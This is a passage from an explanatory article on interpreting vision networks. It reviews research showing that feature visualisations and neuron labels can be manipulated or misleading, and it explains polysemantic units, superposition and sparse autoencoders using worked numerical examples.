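Rebuilding the filters tests whether the label leaves out anything the network uses. If accuracy returns to its original level, detecting vertical edges is enough to explain what these eight units contribute. If it stays low, the network depends on some detail of the trained weights that the label "edge detector" leaves out, such as a response to brightness.

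## Counterexamples: misleading pictures and filters with several roles

Gravity Jack named its filters from images that maximised their activation, assuming that whatever excites a unit most also explains its responses to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built working networks in which this assumption is false. They call a way of picturing units unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant test images.

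### Networks with false pictures

Their first method relies on maximising images never looking like photographs, from the initial random noise to the finished pattern. A small extra network can therefore tell the two apart, and its output can act as a switch.

Suppose that unit F of an object-recognition network responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The switch E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Three new units combine these signals:

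$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Here k is a constant at least as large as any response of D or F. With k = 100, an input that gives D = 3 and F = 8 has these results:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8, the same as F |
| Synthetic image | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3, the same as D |

On photographs, A has the same output as the feather unit. But a program that tries to maximise A only gives it synthetic images, so it maximises D instead and draws a doughnut.

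Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, so that each unit's maximising image was that of a different class. When they replaced D with a filter containing a copy of the Mona Lisa, the maximising image resembled the painting. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the switch is wrong for about one image in 200.

The second method needs no switch. It works because maximising images usually drive a unit far beyond its response to any photograph. Suppose photographs never raise a unit's response above 20, while the optimisation raises it to 100. An added term that stays at zero until the response passes 20 has no effect on photographs, but it can determine what the finished picture looks like. Adding terms of this kind gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet50 nearly identical maximising images. The network's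 accuracy didn't change, and neither did its answers to almost 16,000 photographs from two other collections.

These two results concern maximising images only. The units' responses to photographs stay the same, or almost the same, so activation maps would still be accurate. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a lower threshold would let the added term also affect the 5% of photographs that activate the unit most strongly, which are the ones people usually inspect. The activation maps for those photographs would then change and correctly show what the altered unit does, but it would be a mistake to treat them as typical of the other 95%.

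### The same question in an unaltered network

Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether an ordinary InceptionV1 also processes synthetic images differently from photographs. They used units in the last layer because each is trained to respond to a known class. A good synthetic image for the "cat" unit should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. If $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of one class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{pic}}$ the average between a class's maximising images and its photographs, then the score is

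$$\frac{s_{\text{pic}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the maximising images for a class resemble photographs of that class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that a maximising image for "cat" resembles photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

The test used ten classes with ten maximising images each. The score stayed close to 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain this. In a dataset with none of the training classes, two photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a maximising image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

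Geirhos and colleagues conclude that maximising images do not explain how networks process natural images, which I think goes further than the experiment allows. Cats and aeroplanes both consist of edges, so a low score in the early layers is not surprising. They accept this and rely more on the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the correlation compares the maps position by position, which for the first layer means 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values per image. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, whereas a maximising image may repeat a pattern throughout. An image with the right features in different places would therefore score badly. Averaging each map before comparing the images would show how much of the result comes from layout.

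The experiment also leaves out the filters called edge detectors. With a penalty on squared pixel values, the maximising image of a first-layer filter is the filter itself, so that picture is accurate by construction. Gravity Jack's "left" output is a better candidate for the test, which would only require comparing the output's activation on its HappyMap with its activations on left-facing and other photographs.

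Even a high score would not prove that a picture correctly shows what a unit responds to. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A maximising image of cows on grass would score highly, although the unit does not respond to the cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved how little a maximising image can guarantee, even when the optimisation works perfectly. They treat a unit as a function f from images with pixel values between 0 and 1 to responses between 0 and 1. The viewer knows the images that give the highest and lowest responses, as well as the response values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, and may use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x from this information.

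A viewer who ignores both images can always guess halfway between the two responses, and will never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the main theorem, the two images can't guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction rule and almost any unit, another unit has the same two images and the same two responses, but the rule is wrong about it by at least this amount on some image. A second theorem gives a similar result for the easier question of whether a new image's response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

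An example with two units and two pixels shows why. Let a be the brightness of the left pixel and b the brightness of the right pixel. The first unit computes 0.1 + 0.9a − 0.1b, and the second computes 0.9 + 0.1a − 0.9b.

| Left pixel | Right pixel | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (1) | Black (0) | 1 | 1 |
| Black (0) | White (1) | 0 | 0 |
| White (1) | White (1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
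| Black (0) | Black (0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first unit mostly measures how bright the left pixel is, and the second mostly measures how dark the right pixel is. The same images maximise and minimise both units, but on a plain white image the first is near its maximum and the second is near its minimum.

This is compatible with the result that a linear filter's maximising image is the filter itself, because the two results assume different limits on the image. With a penalty on squared pixel values, the maximising image preserves the relative sizes of the weights. If each pixel only has to stay between 0 and 1, the maximising image is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, so it shows only the signs of the weights.

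Extra knowledge about the unit helps less than one might expect:

| Assumption about the unit | Do the two images guarantee a useful prediction? |
|---|---|
| None, or that it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No |
| It computes a weighted sum whose weights change from region to region, as in a ReLU network | No |
| Its response never falls, or never rises, as pixels get brighter | No |
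| Its response can change only slowly between similar images | Only whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum, and only if the limit is strict |
| It computes one weighted sum of several pixels | No |
| It computes a weighted value of a single pixel, or never changes | Yes |

These worst-case results show that misleading units exist in each category, not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, although they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Borowski and colleagues found that people could successfully predict responses from synthetic images. The theorems are compatible with this finding because some units do behave as viewers expect, but viewers can't tell which ones from the pictures alone.

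The photographs that activate a unit most strongly have the same weakness, since two units can share their top ten images and respond differently to all others. Activation maps from a first-layer filter don't have this weakness, because a single photograph is usually enough to determine the filter's few weights.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1. People tended to score higher on units whose direction of steepest increase changed less over the first steps of the optimisation (the correlation between change in direction and score was −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole optimisation, had almost no correlation with scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

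### Attacks on pictures, photographs and concept labels

Anyone inspecting the architecture could find the extra parts that Geirhos and colleagues added. But in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) changed only the weights, through further training, and could still make a unit's maximising image resemble an unrelated picture. In one ResNet50, this reduced accuracy by one percentage point. In an experiment with 16 networks of different sizes, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 points and the widest 2 to 5. A network as small as Gravity Jack's would probably be hard to alter in this way without obvious damage.

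The set of photographs that most strongly activated each feature changed much less than the maximising images did. Judging by the published overlap scores, about 72 of the top 100 test photographs stayed the same for one altered feature, and about 91 for another. Bareeva and colleagues therefore recommend checking a maximising image against the top photographs.

That check can fail as well. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) changed which photographs most strongly activated units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and accuracy fell by less than half a point. This attack does affect activation maps, because it changes the units' responses to real photographs. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) changed the top photographs and the maximising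 images together, until most units in a layer shared the same ones. But in AlexNet's fifth layer, each unit's overall ranking of photographs changed relatively little. A label tested over a unit's whole range of responses should therefore be harder to fake than one based on the extremes.

Altering the photographs that a labelling method uses can also change its labels, even when the network stays the same. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added faint random noise to the photographs, with a standard deviation of about five grey levels out of 255. This changed about 6% of Network Dissection's labels and 28% of MILAN's descriptions in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. Barely visible changes designed to mislead the method, made to fewer than 10% of the photographs, changed more than 80% of Network Dissection's labels in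 the higher layers.

Some of these changes may be trivial. Any new name counts as a change in a Network Dissection label, so a unit that fits two concepts almost equally well can switch between them after a tiny change in its maps. Colour and texture labels were more stable than object labels, and in a middle layer the faint noise changed none of Network Dissection's labels. These results are reassuring about the names people give early filters.

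The results with random noise are the most relevant to a face-pose network, because any camera adds some noise, even without an attacker. Adding similar noise to the CMU photographs and labelling the filters again would show which labels stay the same.

### Does an altered network count as evidence?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that a reliable method shouldn't depend on the good intentions of whoever built the network. This is a good reason for an auditor who has to inspect someone else's network to take the doughnut switch seriously. Researchers who trained their own face-pose network would not have built such a switch into it, so for them the altered networks prove only that a false picture is possible. Geirhos and colleagues also point out, however, that neither their comparison of activations nor their theorems assume bad intentions.

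The gap that the second method exploited is more relevant to them because it existed before anyone altered the network. If a maximising image drives a unit much harder than any photograph does, it shows the unit's behaviour in a range that no training image reached, so training did not correct that behaviour. The gap was smaller in a ResNet50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, where some photographs even excited a unit slightly more than its maximising image did. Anyone who publishes a maximising image could therefore report the unit's response to it beside its highest response to a photograph, since a large difference makes the picture weak evidence for a name.

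Other evidence from unaltered networks is mixed. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did. But *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows maximising images for six concepts, including cats, boats and pool tables, that are consistent with the matching photographs and exaggerate features of the right concept. Each concept corresponds to a combination of units instead of a single one. Neither these six examples nor the results from altered networks show how often maximising images mislead.

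### Units with several roles

Even an accurate picture can lead to a bad name if a unit has more than one role. Units that respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input are called polysemantic. *Zoom In* describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its maximising images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork as separate things, so the unit doesn't seem to be responding to a shape that cats and cars share. The dog-face unit that also responded to flowers on a blanket may be a similar case.

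Polysemantic units are different from units with one broad role. A unit that responds to human and animal faces can have one accurate name, but the label for a unit that responds to cats and cars has to list both. Polysemantic units also occur in early layers. For example, InceptionV1's fifth layer has "double curve" units, which respond to curves in two very different orientations.

One explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. Suppose a layer of a face-pose network has two units and needs to represent three features:

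| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Border between hair and wall | 10 | 0 |
| Rim of sunglasses | 0 | 10 |
| Ear | 10 | 10 |

Both units are polysemantic. Unit 1 responds equally to hair borders and ears, so "ear detector" and "hair-border detector" are both wrong. But the next layer can still recover all three features if only one is present at a time. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two responses, it can compute

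$$\text{hair} = \text{ReLU}(u_1-u_2), \quad \text{rim} = \text{ReLU}(u_2-u_1), \quad \text{ear} = \text{ReLU}(u_1+u_2-10)$$

For an ear, these give 0, 0 and 10. For a hair border, they give 10, 0 and 0.

The system fails when a hair border and a rim appear at the same position, because together they give 10 and 10, which the next layer treats as an ear. Superposition therefore works best for rare features. If each feature appears independently at 1% of positions, the two coincide at only one position in 10,000, and the error may do little harm to the network's performance. If each appears at half of all positions, they coincide at a quarter of them.

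Ablation is also harder to interpret when a filter has several roles. Setting unit 1 to zero removes the signal for hair borders, but it also changes the pair of activations for every ear from 10 and 10 to 0 and 10, which the next layer classifies as the rim of sunglasses. The resulting errors could be mistaken for evidence that unit 1 is an ear detector, although half of its role is to signal hair borders.

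*Zoom In* describes what may be a real case of superposition. In the layer after InceptionV1's window-and-wheel car unit, the car feature is spread over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors. Labelling each of those units only as a dog detector would omit its role in representing cars.

### Single units and random mixtures

If features can be combinations of units, it isn't obvious why anyone should name single units. In an early study published in 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most excite single units with those that most excite random mixtures of units, and found no difference.

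A random mixture of units can have more consistent top images than a real unit, as in the two-unit example. A mixture of 0.6 times unit 1 and 0.8 times unit 2 gives 6 for a hair border, 8 for a rim and 14 for an ear. All of its strongest images would be ears, as they would for any other mixture with two positive weights. The strongest images for unit 1 alone would be half ears and half hair borders.

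But the mixture still gives 6 and 8 for the other two features, so "ear detector" describes only its strongest responses. This may be why random mixtures did much worse in the rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues, which measured responses across a collection of images. Single units are better candidates for names than random mixtures, but carefully chosen mixtures might be better than single units.

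### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used to divide up the responses of unit 44, can find such mixtures. If x is the list of a layer's activations at one position, the autoencoder rebuilds it from a larger set of features:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, meaning a particular mixture of units, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature at the position, which is never negative. In a common version, training minimises

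$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between them.

In the two-unit example, an ear gives x = (10, 10). The autoencoder could rebuild this from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a strength of 10, which incurs a penalty of 20λ. It could also use the single direction (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 14.1, which incurs a penalty of 14.1λ. The second penalty is lower, so training favours a separate ear feature, which neither unit provides.

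Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as inputs. She looked at photographs from ten levels of response, not only the strongest, which guards against the mistake in the butterfly example. One unit in the fifth layer responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

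The clearest results are the curve features that fill the gaps between the known curve detectors. Gorton confirmed their orientations with drawn curves, which are stronger evidence than well-chosen photographs. Gorton also found other features that closely match the known units.

A double-curve unit divided less cleanly, into two features for single curves, one for each orientation, and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. When she trained two more autoencoders with a higher λ, the third feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened.

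### More faithful, or easier to name?

The change in the double-curve feature fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because λ is a setting of the autoencoder, not of InceptionV1. A stronger penalty may produce tidier features whether or not the network uses them separately. Confirming the suspicion would require testing whether later layers respond differently to the two curves.

An autoencoder can also add a feature that the network doesn't use. Suppose the layer with two units has no ear feature, but hair borders and sunglasses rims often appear together. When they do, the activations are again (10, 10), and the autoencoder can again reduce its penalty from 20λ to 14.1λ by adding a combined feature. That feature would be easy to name, and its top photographs would fit the name, even if every later layer processed hair and rims separately.

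The reconstruction is imperfect too. For a single feature with a direction of length 1 and an ideal strength of 14.1, the total is lowest at 14.1 − λ/2, so the penalty makes the feature slightly too weak. A small error like this may not matter, but it could remove something the network's accuracy depends on. Replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring accuracy again would show whether it does.

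A fair test of whether a network depends on a single feature is to subtract that feature from the activations and compare the damage with the damage from subtracting a random direction of the same size. Gorton relied mainly on photographs and maximising images, plus drawn curves for the curve features. These show what a feature responds to, but not whether InceptionV1 depends on it.

Researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders to newer vision models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses the resulting features to build a simplified replacement for parts of the network. This tests the features more strictly than a gallery of examples does, because the replacement's outputs can differ from the original network's.

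Maximising images can be misleading for directions as well as for single units. Bareeva and colleagues also altered a vision transformer in which the feature was a direction. Afterwards, the feature identified its original class as well as before, but its maximising image resembled a penguin. The autoencoder's features therefore need the same checks on ordinary photographs as single units do.

A sparse autoencoder trained on the CMU photographs might learn features that suit the hair and clothes of the 20 people in them and the walls behind them. In a network that takes 128×128 pictures without padding, the first layer's maps have 126×126 positions, so the 624 photographs would provide about 9.9 million lists of activations. Gorton used roughly as many in each pass of training, but hers came from more than a million varied images. Training one autoencoder on ten of the people and another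 on the other ten would show which features appear in both.
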